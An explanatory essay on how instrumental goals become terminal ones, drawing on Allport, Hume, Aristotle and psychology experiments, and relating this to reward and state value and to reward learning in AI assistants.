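# When human means turn into ends and what reward learning should target

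## What does it mean for a means to become an end?

People often start doing something for what it brings and later seem to want it for its own sake. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) gave the example of a former sailor who craves the sea. The man first went to sea to earn a living, and any love he had for it grew out of that struggle. He may now be a wealthy banker with no need for a sailor's wages, yet his craving persists and even grows stronger. Allport thought a motive can outlast the one it grew from, and he called this functional autonomy. He offered the example as an appeal to common sense, and it is useful here mainly for clarifying what would have to be true for a means to have become an end.

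An instrumental goal, or means, is something a person wants because they expect it to lead to something else. A terminal goal, or end, is something a person wants for its own sake. An acquired end is a terminal goal that the same person first pursued only as a means. In Allport's example, going to sea was an instrumental goal for a young sailor and had become an acquired end by the time he was a banker.

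English uses the verb "want" for both means and ends. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives the example of a man who wants to keep his sister alive and wants to give her penicillin. Only the first is plausibly a terminal goal. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

One way to tell a means from an end is to keep asking why. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume added that the man might also answer the question about health by saying that he needs it to work, works to get money, and wants money because it is the instrument of pleasure. Health is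 a means in both chains, to avoiding pain in the first and to pleasure in the second.

Hume held that such a chain has to stop, because we cannot go on forever wanting each thing for the sake of another. Aristotle had argued similarly in *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be empty. The argument shows that each chain stops somewhere, but not that they all stop at the same place. Both of Hume's chains stop at pleasure or pain, but a parent might give "because I want my child to be well" as a last answer, and nothing in the method rules that out.

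A person can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. Philosophers often call the first sort of desire intrinsic, even when the person also has a further reason. So a means can become an end without ceasing to be a means. Even if the sailor had kept drawing wages, he could have come to want the sea for itself, though this would have been harder to notice.

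The other complication is that a person can answer "why?" without naming a further result. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want to refrain from shouting at a noisy passer-by. Philosophers call this a realizer desire, because keeping quiet is itself tolerant behaviour rather than a cause of tolerance later. If the banker wants adventure and regards a voyage as an adventure, the voyage is an instance of his end, not a means, as the wages are.

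### The removal test

Asking people why they want something depends on them knowing their own reasons, and they often do not. A second method is to take away the further result, or imagine it gone, and see whether they still want the thing. In Yudkowsky's example, a man wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he pockets his car keys. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys back out, because he wanted to drive only for the chocolate. Aristotle applied the same test to honour, pleasure, reason and virtue and got the opposite result: "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". He added that we also choose them for the sake of happiness.

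A little arithmetic shows what the test picks out. In the simplest model of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and scores an action by its expected utility:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (utility of the outcome × probability of the outcome given the action)

Yudkowsky's penicillin case represents terminal goals as utilities and instrumental goals as beliefs about what leads to what. The sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. Penicillin has no utility of its own, so its advantage comes entirely from the probabilities. If the drug stopped working and her chance of surviving were 0.3 either way, that advantage would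 disappear, but the utility of her survival would still be 1.

The test has to remove benefits without adding downsides, because a terminal goal can be outweighed by a bigger one. Yudkowsky would not give his sister penicillin if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but that doesn't make her life merely a means. A banker who stays ashore because his wife is ill may still want to go to sea for its own sake.

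Psychologists use a laboratory test similar to the removal test, called outcome devaluation, in which they make the result of an act worthless and check whether the act continues. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates the logic with a rat that has learned to run through a maze to water. The experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot, researchers take this as evidence that it had been pursuing a goal. If it keeps running, they usually infer a habit. But devaluation measures behavior, whereas the removal test is about what someone wants. Continued running alone would not show whether the rat was acting from habit or had come to like the run.

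### Four lookalikes

The removal test can therefore mislead. An activity may continue after its original purpose has gone, and so look like an acquired end, for at least four other reasons: the person may do it out of habit, without any desire to; they may wrongly believe it is still useful; it may bring a present benefit that nobody has noticed; or they may have partly enjoyed it from the start.

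Habit is the simplest way for a means to outlast its original purpose. If wanting something were just a tendency to bring it about, a woman with a stutter would want to stutter. To avoid that result, many philosophers say that a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to get it. This suggests testing for a desire by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the person looks for another. A former sailor who now works as a banker but still wakes at four to stand watch is acting from habit. If he charters a boat when the ferry stops running, he wants to be at sea.

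The psychologist William McDougall objected to the idea that mechanisms turn into motives. If they did, he argued, the skills we practise most should drive us hardest, yet nobody walks or gets dressed out of a passion for it. Allport accepted most of this argument. He replied that a perfected skill seldom supplies its own drive, but that skills still being learned do, such as a child's first steps, and so do pursuits like art or science that nobody ever finishes. This reply answers the objection but narrows his theory, which no longer covers activities that have become fully automatic.

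A false belief is harder to see from outside, because a person who holds one really does want the thing. Allport mentions a miser who learned thrift in dire need and goes on hoarding when the need has passed. He may now want the hoard for itself, or he may wrongly expect to be poor again, in which case saving is still a means. One way to tell is to change the belief and see whether the desire fades, as a purely instrumental desire should once the person is convinced that the expected result will not come. This test is hard to apply to the miser, because a fear of poverty can persist despite repeated evidence that he has enough money.

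Hidden benefits, such as status or the approval of friends, can also keep an activity going after its obvious result has gone. Aristotle suspected this of honour. People seem to seek honour for itself, but he observed that they want it from those with good judgment who know them, and on account of their virtue. This selectiveness suggests that they want reassurance that they are good. Other cases can be tested the same way, by looking at which versions of a thing a person will accept and asking what those versions have in common. If the banker enjoys sailing only when his clients can see the yacht, he probably doesn't value sailing for itself.

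Allport tried to rule out this explanation with the example of a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his standards cost him money. Neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on those standards any longer. But he may still be protecting his opinion of himself, or avoiding the discomfort of looking at bad work.

If we push the search for hidden benefits far enough, though, no end except pleasure will be left. Getting what we want usually pleases us, so a sceptic can always name the pleasure as the real goal. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have attached a feeling of importance to the choice. But that answer is about what went on in her mind as she chose, while the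 original claim was about the future she was trying to bring about. A hidden benefit counts against an acquired end only if the wanting depends on it, so that the person would lose interest if they knew the benefit was gone. Pleasure that comes merely from getting what one already wanted does not meet that condition.

The remaining lookalike is an end the person had from the start. The sailor may have loved the sea at nineteen, with the wages as one reason among several. If he kept sailing without wages, he would then be pursuing an old end rather than a means that had become one. Allport's example rules this out by stipulating how the craving began. With real people, the removal test cannot settle the matter because it only shows what they want now. To call an end acquired, an observer also needs evidence from the beginning that the person would have quit if the pay had stopped. Memories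 are poor evidence for this, since someone who loves the sea today may easily misremember having always loved it.

### Wanting a thing and its being worth wanting

All of this concerns whether the person wants the thing for itself, which is a psychological question. Whether it is worth wanting for itself is a separate, evaluative question with its own chain of whys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example in which someone asks why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it meets their needs, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Sooner or later the answer is that something "just is" good, and the goodness of the earlier items derives from it.

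The evaluative question has its own version of the removal test. The British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed imagining a thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He later held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. Final value is a broader notion, the value something has for its own sake, whatever that value depends on. The difference matters for acquired ends because their value, if they have any, may depend on a person's history with them, which Moore's test would remove.

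The two chains can stop in different places. When Aristotle wrote that wealth is "merely useful", he was denying that it is the good we should be seeking. John Stuart Mill thought people could come to want money for itself. A miser who did would be a counterexample to the claim that nobody wants money except to spend it, but not to Aristotle's claim. A person may also find no appeal in something that is good for its own sake. Showing that the banker's craving passes every check above would establish that he wants the sea for its own sake, but leave open whether the sea is worth wanting that way.

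### Reward, state value and reward learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn to act so as to collect a high numerical score. Its distinction between reward and state value is close to the one between ends and means. Reward is the number for how good a state is in itself. State value, which is unrelated to "value" in the ethical sense, is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Abel and Ho explain that researchers normally represent an agent's goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible experience. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because these numbers matter through the preferences they express.

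In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, whose AI assistant observes her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like them better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose Alice eats for health. Vegetables have a reward of −1, ice cream has a reward of 2, and the good health that follows only from vegetables has a reward of 10. The state value of eating vegetables is −1 + 10 = 9, against 2 for ice cream, so she picks vegetables. Now suppose instead that she enjoys vegetables and gives no thought to health: vegetables have a reward of 3 and ice cream 1. She picks vegetables again. The removal test distinguishes the two cases by giving her a pill that keeps her equally healthy whatever she eats. For the Alice who ate for health, vegetables are still worth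 9 but ice cream is now worth 12, so she switches. The Alice who enjoys vegetables keeps choosing them.

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from people's choices, ratings or other behaviour, so that an AI system can pursue it. In one common method, people choose between pairs of short sequences of events, and the system looks for the reward function that would make those choices most likely. When Alice chooses vegetables, the assistant has to work out how much she chose them for their own sake and how much for what she expected to follow.

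An acquired end makes reward learning harder. Suppose Alice starts eating vegetables for her health and, some years later, wants them for their own sake. Her reward for eating vegetables has risen from −1 to 3, but she has chosen them every day, so her choices give no sign of the change. Abel and Ho note that researchers typically treat goals as fixed. A learner built on that assumption would try to fit one reward function to both periods.

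When the pill arrives, the assistant has to decide whether vegetables belong in the reward function or were only a means to health. If it treats them as an end while Alice still eats them only for her health, it will needlessly keep serving food she dislikes, an example of what Marklund and colleagues call conflation. If it treats them as a means after she has come to want them for themselves, it will stop serving them because she used to eat them for a different reason.

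## How could a means become an end?

In Alice's case, the reward for eating vegetables simply rose from −1 to 3. In a real person, something has to cause such a change, and psychologists have proposed several possible processes. Depending on the process, once the original result disappears, the motive might fade, persist, or persist even though the activity no longer gives any pleasure.

The oldest explanation is the association of ideas. In 1731 John Gay, an English clergyman, argued that we first value things because they bring us pleasure, then connect them with the pleasure so firmly that we cannot think of one without the other. He thought the connection could last after we forgot how it arose, and even after the thing stopped doing us any good. One of his examples was money, which some people come to regard as happiness itself. David Hartley, a physician, built a general theory of psychology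 on the idea in *Observations on Man* (1749), and Mill later used it in his ethics.

Association leaves open whether two ideas stay connected after they stop occurring together. Gay expected the connection to last, but if the ideas joined because they kept occurring together, we might expect them to separate once they stop. Later psychologists have disagreed about which happens, and why.

### Allport's functional autonomy

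When Allport wrote in 1937, most theorists of motivation traced adult motives back to a few drives that everyone shares. McDougall thought the parental instinct was the source of a bric-a-brac collector's enthusiasm, as well as a philanthropist's or a mother's. Psychoanalysts did much the same with the sexual instinct. Allport found this implausible because people pursue too many kinds of things for a short list of instincts to explain.

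In his view, any remaining bond between an adult motive and the one it grew from is "historical, not functional". A grown tree came from a seed, but the seed no longer feeds it. A musician may have started practising hard because someone sneered at his playing. That explains how he mastered the instrument, but not why he loves it now that nobody sneers.

Allport adapted this idea from Robert Woodworth, an American psychologist who distinguished mechanisms from drives in 1918. A mechanism is behaviour that serves some purpose, and a drive is whatever sets that behaviour going. If hunger makes someone learn to fish, hunger is the drive and fishing is a mechanism. Woodworth thought that a mechanism could in time become a drive, so that the person wants to go fishing even when they aren't hungry.

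Allport's reply to McDougall limited the principle to skills that a person is still perfecting. It also suggests why a means could become an end. Allport thought of a motive as a tension that pushes towards completion, like the tension people feel when a job is half finished. In work that is never finished, the tension keeps returning.

Besides his everyday examples, Allport listed nine kinds of evidence from research and clinical work. Much of it concerns simple repetition. A baby throws down a spoon again and again. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long route to food kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. One experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month later the rats still made many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Molluscs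 that burrow in time with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory. All of this could be habit or bodily rhythm, and some of it did not last long.

Allport also pointed to unfinished tasks, which people remember better than finished ones and return to even when someone tries to stop them. The task seems to supply its own motive, but the motive ends when the task does. Fears and compulsions last longer: a single accident can leave a lifelong phobia, and tics and anxieties often persist after a patient has learned where they came from. What persists seems stronger than habit, but the patient would usually be glad to lose it.

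The cases closest to acquired ends involve interests and attachments. A student who takes a subject because it is compulsory may become absorbed in it for life. A mother who at first looks after an unwanted child for fear of the neighbours and the law may stand by that child decades later, even when the neighbours criticise her for it. Allport added that people with a strong interest in art notice and remember more art news in the paper, so an interest seems to direct attention once it has formed. He also argued that if curiosity or maternal care is learned rather than instinctive, it must have become independent of whatever first led people to learn it.

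These cases are more persuasive than the mollusc example, but Allport offers little evidence about how they began. The student may already have had an undiscovered taste for the subject. Allport also cites factory research in which workers who sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after it ended, but they may simply have got used to working faster.

An obvious objection is that Allport named the change without explaining it. The cases of the molluscs, the phobic patient and the student are alike only in that something continued after its original cause had gone, and the reason was probably not the same in every case. His later definition, from 1961, has the same weakness. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), in an encyclopedia entry on functional autonomy, quote him as defining it as an acquired system of motivation whose tensions differ in kind from the ones it developed from. This describes motivation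 before and after the change, but not how the change happened. By then he had also divided the concept in two. "Perseverative" autonomy covered repetitive behaviour such as addictions and routines, while "propriate" autonomy covered interests and values central to a person's sense of self.

The objection seems right but limited. Allport accepted that motives could form through conditioning, imitation and other processes, and he claimed that the resulting motives could then last on their own. That may be true whatever the process is. But unless we know the process, we cannot say which means will become ends or how long the change should take. His idea about unfinished tasks comes closest to describing such a process, and it fits science and craft better than it fits a miser's hoarding.

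### Secondary reinforcement and cached value

Behaviourists proposed a more definite process, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. When a neutral thing repeatedly comes just before a reward, animals start to work for that thing as well. *The dark side of emotion*, a review of research on addiction, describes rats on stimulant drugs that compulsively pressed a lever for a cue that had earlier accompanied water. Money is the standard human example. Effort might acquire value in a similar way, an idea known as learned industriousness.

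Reinforcement learning gives an exact version of this process. The learner stores an estimate of how good each state is, called a cached value, and corrects it after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received + discount × value of the next state − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the learner expected. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) explains that people appear to use such errors to estimate long-run rewards. The learning rate sets how far each error moves the estimate. The discount makes later rewards count for less.

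Suppose someone works for money and spends the money on food. Food gives a reward of 10, while work and money give no reward of their own. The discount factor is 0.9. Once the person has learned the sequence, money has a value of 10 because food comes straight after it. Work is one step earlier, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now suppose food stops being rewarding, and the learning rate is 0.5. The next time the person spends money on food, the value of money falls to 10 + 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5. The time after that it falls to 2.5. If the person goes through the whole sequence each time, from work to money to food, the values change like this:

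| Unrewarding meals so far | Value of money | Value of work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.81 |

Work loses value more slowly than money does. After the first bad meal, the value of work is still 9, because on that round work led to money that had not yet lost any value. Work is not yet an end, because its cached value will fall toward zero, as money's will. But an observer who saw the person go back to work as keenly as ever might conclude that it had become one.

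Suppose instead that the person has also come to want money for itself, so that getting it gives a reward of 4. Work then starts with a value of 4 + 9 = 13. When food stops being rewarding, the value of work falls towards 4 and goes no lower. An acquired end would therefore show up as motivation that remains after the original reward is gone.

The formula cannot create this floor because it changes values but not rewards. However often the person goes from work to money to food, money will never gain a reward of its own. Secondary reinforcement can explain why people pursue a means eagerly, and why they continue for a while after it has become useless, as animals sometimes do in outcome devaluation experiments. To explain an acquired end, we also need a process that changes rewards.

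Cached values fade with experience, not with time. Allport's sailor left the sea while voyages still brought him wages. If he then worked in a bank for thirty years, he never made the unpaid voyages that would have lowered the value he stored at nineteen, so he might still feel drawn to the sea. A few such voyages should end the craving. This account fits the craving better than Allport allowed, although it does not explain why the craving would grow stronger.

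Phobias raise a similar issue. Allport noted that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows, and he took lifelong phobias to show that human associations can last without such reinforcement. But someone who avoids cars after a crash never has the uneventful journeys that would correct the fear. Allport repeated the advice that drivers should drive again straight after an accident. His explanation was that fear becomes fixed if left alone, and he cited an experiment in which a conditioned fear was harder to remove after a day's delay. The simple formula above does not predict this, so it cannot fully explain fear.

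### Means-ends fusion

A newer theory puts more emphasis on how an activity feels to the person doing it. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that people are intrinsically motivated when they see an activity as its own end. This happens when the activity and its goal fuse in their minds. They expect the fusion to be stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when the activity serves only that goal, when the two are similar, and when the goal follows quickly. Feelings associated with the goal then transfer to the activity.

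Hume's chain of whys stops when a person has no further reason to give. With fusion it may stop earlier, because the person no longer separates the activity from what it brings. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley observe that it would be strange to ask someone why they are taking a stroll in the park. The same walk is a means when someone is walking to work and watching the time. Fishbach and Woolley also think that almost any goal can fuse with an activity, including money. A gambler wants to win, but connects winning so closely with pulling the lever that pulling it is exciting too.

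Surprisingly, the theory implies that giving people an extra reason to do something can make them less keen, because it weakens the activity's link to the original reason. Fishbach and Woolley describe an experiment in which children aged three to five ate less of a food, such as carrots, after hearing that it would help them learn to read or count. If that applies to adults, telling Alice how healthy her vegetables are might make it harder for her to come to want them for their own sake.

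Experiments on the timing of rewards provide a more direct test. Woolley and Fishbach reported in *It's about time* (2018) that people found a task more interesting when a bonus came sooner. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the experiment with 87 Chinese students, who read an extract from the *Meditations* and rated their interest and enjoyment on a seven-point scale. All received a basic payment. Those who expected a 5-yuan bonus straight afterwards gave an average rating of 5.15, compared with 4.41 for those who expected it three days later and 3.77 for those who expected no bonus.

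The students might have been pleased about the money and mistaken this for interest in the book. So Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 58 students came back after three days to read another extract. By then one group had already received its bonus and knew that no more money was coming, while the other was about to be paid. The group that already had its bonus still gave higher ratings, at 5.18 against 4.41.

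This is close to a removal test, and the result suggests that enjoyment can outlast the reward that increased it. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and the second experiment had no comparison group that never expected a bonus. The students also rated their enjoyment in a laboratory they had agreed to return to, which doesn't show whether they would have picked up the book at home a year later.

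Many other experiments suggest the opposite. Chicago Booth, a business school, describes a review of 101 studies in which people who had been paid for an activity did less of it after the payment stopped than people who had never been paid. In the best-known experiment of this type, children who liked drawing drew less after they had received an award for it. To try to reconcile such results with their theory, Fishbach and Woolley argue that the award gave the children a second reason to draw and so weakened the link between drawing and expressing themselves. Workers already expect pay, so paying them sooner strengthens an existing link. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the fact that all of Liu's students were getting paid anyway. But it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers decide before an experiment whether a reward belongs to the activity or is an extra.

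Melnikoff and colleagues made fusion measurable. In their computer game, a tile appears briefly and players try to hit a key before it vanishes. Whether they hit or miss affects their chance of a ten-cent jackpot. The researchers measured the link between means and end by its mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about one disappears when you learn the other:

mutual information = uncertainty about the means − uncertainty about the means once you know the end

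Say a player hits half of the tiles. If a hit always wins and a miss always loses, the mutual information is 1 bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. If a hit wins 90% of the time and a miss 10%, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. At 60% and 40%, it is only 0.03 bits. The player earns an average of five cents per tile in all three versions, so pay cannot explain any difference in absorption.

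In two experiments, with 365 and 249 players, people became more absorbed as the mutual information rose. Another 244 people played versions in which a miss cost nothing, cost two cents, or had an even chance of either. Players found the version with the uncertain penalty more absorbing than the one without penalties, even though it paid slightly less on average. The uncertain version had more mutual information, 1.5 bits compared with 1.

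People can therefore stay absorbed in an activity, or become more so, while its rewards shrink. But if no tile could ever win a jackpot, a hit would give no information about winning, so the mutual information would be zero and the absorption should disappear. A gambler should likewise stop being absorbed in a slot machine that never pays out. Someone can therefore be absorbed in an activity, and even say that they are doing it for its own sake, when it is still a means that they would soon drop if the rewards stopped.

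Feelings that have already spread to an activity might last longer than this calculation implies, as Liu's students suggest. Fishbach and Woolley mention pigeons that become visibly excited while pecking for food, and suggest that they value pecking as an end in itself. But the food was still coming. To support that conclusion, an experimenter would have to stop the food and find that the pigeons kept pecking for some reason other than habit.

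### Wanting without liking

Fusion links motivation closely to enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the two depend on different brain systems and that one can occur without the other. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards something. Cues often trigger this pull, and a person may not be aware of it. Liking is the pleasure that the thing gives.

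The first evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers can use these reactions to measure liking. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and drink but still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more without making them like it more. These results were evidence against the view, held by many scientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure.

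Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes this system more reactive in some people, and that the change can last for years. Cues such as the sight of a syringe then set off stronger "wanting", even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before, or less. Vulnerability varies, and only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported feeling nothing from either and said both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. Asking them why would not have helped, because they did not believe they were choosing cocaine.

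The pull can also attach to things that merely lead to a reward. When a signal regularly comes before food, some rats approach the signal instead of the place where the food arrives. Drug users sometimes go after pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. In both cases, something that was once only a sign of reward has become attractive in its own right, which the work-money-food calculation could not explain.

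Habit does not explain such persistence well in addiction, because addicted people often have to find money, find a supplier and negotiate a purchase, and they invent new ways of doing this when the old ones fail. Someone following a fixed routine would not do that. The other main alternative is that people take drugs to relieve the distress of withdrawal, which would make the drug a means to relief. Robinson and Berridge accept that this is often part of the explanation. But people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and some become addicted to drugs such as cocaine that cause only weak withdrawal. Researchers still disagree, and some put more weight on distress and on a loss of dopamine activity.

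It is doubtful whether this kind of "wanting" gives someone a new terminal goal. A person who "wants" a drug may sincerely wish to quit and expect little pleasure from it. The "wanting" can also come and go with its cues. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until landing approaches and they will soon be able to smoke. Most of the evidence concerns drugs and food, so applying it to a banker's longing for the sea would be speculative.

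### What each explanation predicts

Telling these explanations apart requires the person to do the activity repeatedly without the original result, while someone records whether they continue and how much they enjoy it. Just waiting to see whether the motive lasts is not enough, because a cached value can stay unchanged for decades and a craving can disappear until the right cue comes along. If the banker spent a summer sailing for no pay, he would lose interest trip by trip if a cached value were driving him, but keep sailing if it had become an acquired end. If he kept booking trips and found each one dull, he might be "wanting" the sea without liking it.

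More than one process may operate in the same person. For example, a cached value could keep a young sailor at sea through the first miserable months, giving him time to develop the skills and interests that Allport thought could become motives in their own right.

| Explanation | What happens to the motive when the result disappears? | Does the pleasure last? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | Fades as soon as the person learns that the result has gone | Only if the activity was already pleasant |
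| Association of ideas | Persists for as long as the mental link does | Yes, because the thing still brings pleasure to mind |
| Cached value | Fades with each unrewarding repetition, but stays high if the person never repeats the activity | No clear prediction |
| Functional autonomy | Persists, at least while the skill or interest remains unfinished | Usually for interests, but not for phobias and compulsions |
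| Means-ends fusion | Can persist while rewards shrink, but should fade if the activity stops leading to the goal | Yes at first, then fades with the motive |
| Wanting without liking | Persists or grows, often in bursts when cues appear | Not necessarily |

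## Do people want money for its own sake?

Money is the usual example of an acquired end, and Mill based an argument about morality on it, but testing whether people want money for its own sake is hard. An experimenter can stop a sailor's wages and see whether he still sails, but cannot remove everything money buys and still have money, because money that buys nothing is only paper and metal. Psychologists have tried to get around this problem by inventing new currencies and by letting people earn more of something than they could use.

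### Points and ice cream

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied what it called a medium, a token such as points or money that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, one group of students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task for vanilla, which is generally the more popular flavour.

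A separate group had nearly the same choice, with points added. Six minutes of work earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla but needed 100 for pistachio. The points changed neither the work nor the ice cream, yet more than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

Hsee and colleagues explain their results by three illusions. The ice-cream experiment seems to involve an illusion of advantage, since 100 points look better than 60 even if the student would rather have what 60 points buy. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty. Suppose a task always earns 100 points, which buy a raffle ticket. The points are certain, so it is easy to forget that the prize is not. The third illusion is linearity. Suppose each hour of work earns 10 points, and 10, 20 and 30 points buy vouchers worth £10, £14 and £16. The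 third hour earns as many points as the first but adds only £2 to the voucher, so someone who counts points may work too long.

The students had never seen these points before, so they were not acting from habit or old fondness. But the points had also hardly had time to become an acquired end, and the students traded them for ice cream at the first opportunity. More probably, they made a mistake about means. A bigger number usually signals a better deal, and they did not check whether it did here. Some may even have chosen reasonably given what they believed, if they expected the pistachio to be especially good because it required more points.

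### Earning more than one can eat

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people keep working after they have earned enough. This is hard to judge in ordinary life, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. The researchers therefore designed an experiment that ruled out these reasons.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure. Each participant sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music for five minutes. They could press a button to interrupt the music with a short noise like someone sawing wood, which stood for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Participants could eat what they had earned in the next five minutes, but they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home.

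High earners expected to eat just under four chocolates, according to Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, a consultancy's critique of the study. They earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. At 20 noises per chocolate, they listened to about 214 noises, though 86 would have earned everything they ate. Low earners listened to about 300 noises and earned only 2.5 chocolates. The researchers concluded that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, so they overearn most when the pay is good. They called this mindless accumulation.

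High earners may have been cautious, since they could not be sure how hungry they would be. The next experiment makes this unlikely as a general explanation, because earning too much left people worse off. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and the computer fitted all the jokes they had earned into three minutes, so anyone who earned too many saw them go by too fast to enjoy. The best number was about 6.6. Participants who started work straight away earned 11.3, while those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

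To test whether people just liked pressing the button or found it less dull than sitting still, the researchers ran a version with an earnings cap. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that some participants who reached 12 chocolates saw a message saying that they could earn no more, while others learned that they could carry on. Everyone knew that they could still listen to the noise. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises research papers, both groups ate about seven chocolates, but the group without a cap earned about 15 and the group with one earned about 9. People with a cap listened to less noise and more music. They were also happier while they worked and while they ate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game*.

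These results count against the idea that people had come to want the chocolates for their own sake, as well as against habit and enjoyment of the work as explanations. If people wanted the pile for its own sake, they should still want it after thinking about how many they would eat, and a cap on the pile should annoy them. But a moment's thought removed nearly all of the excess in the joke experiment, and the cap made people happier. Apparently they had not been thinking about what the chocolates were for.

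The participants may also have pressed the button because they thought the experimenters expected it, and taken the message about the cap as permission to stop. Chocolate is also a poor stand-in for money, because people already like it and haven't spent decades being paid in it. The study does show that people can pile up more than they will use without wanting the pile, but it cannot show that nobody wants money for its own sake. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the result might apply to real life, and called for field studies to find out.

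If it does apply, some people who work long hours for money they never spend are like the high earners with their chocolates. They started working overtime when they needed the money and haven't asked since whether they still need it. Asking them what the extra money is for should then lead them to cut their hours. If they have an answer, or feel they don't need one, their behavior needs another explanation.

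### Money as a tool and money as a drug

In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) collected a much wider range of evidence. They began by asking why money is a very strong incentive when it has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for humans to have evolved an instinct for it. They cite a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. The patients lasted about 45 seconds unaided, 75 under strong urging or hypnosis, and 110 when the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill for beating their record.

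A strong desire need not be terminal. Someone locked out in a snowstorm badly wants his key, but only to get inside. In Lea and Webley's tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. In their drug theory, money also triggers a natural motive without delivering what that motive evolved to secure. Saccharin similarly tastes sweet without providing nourishment, and a greylag goose will try to brood an Easter egg. Lea and Webley suggest that money triggers human urges to trade and to play with small objects. They think we need both theories to explain why people want money.

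Lea and Webley's distinction between tool and drug theories of money is about what a motive does for survival, whereas the distinction between means and ends is about what a person wants. They count both Allport's functional autonomy and secondary reinforcement as drug theories, but a desire that came from secondary reinforcement should fade once money stops buying anything. Evidence against the tool theory is therefore not necessarily evidence that people have come to want money for its own sake.

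Much of their evidence concerns how people perceive or calculate money. Children overestimate the size of coins, for example, but a coin might look bigger to them because of what it buys. People are also prone to "money illusion", responding to a sum of money rather than its purchasing power. A worker who prefers a 5% rise when prices go up by 6% to no rise when prices stay still has chosen to be slightly poorer. This worker seems to care about what the money will buy but to have misjudged it.

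The same problem affects a test that Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace proposed in a commentary on the theory. Air miles resemble money but buy far fewer things, so if money has a drug-like pull, people might overvalue air miles even more. In a British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median offer was NZ$50 for 1,000 points worth about NZ$12.50 in cheap tickets. Kemp and Grace took this as support for the theory. But few people know what an air mile is worth, and bad guesses would produce the same figures.

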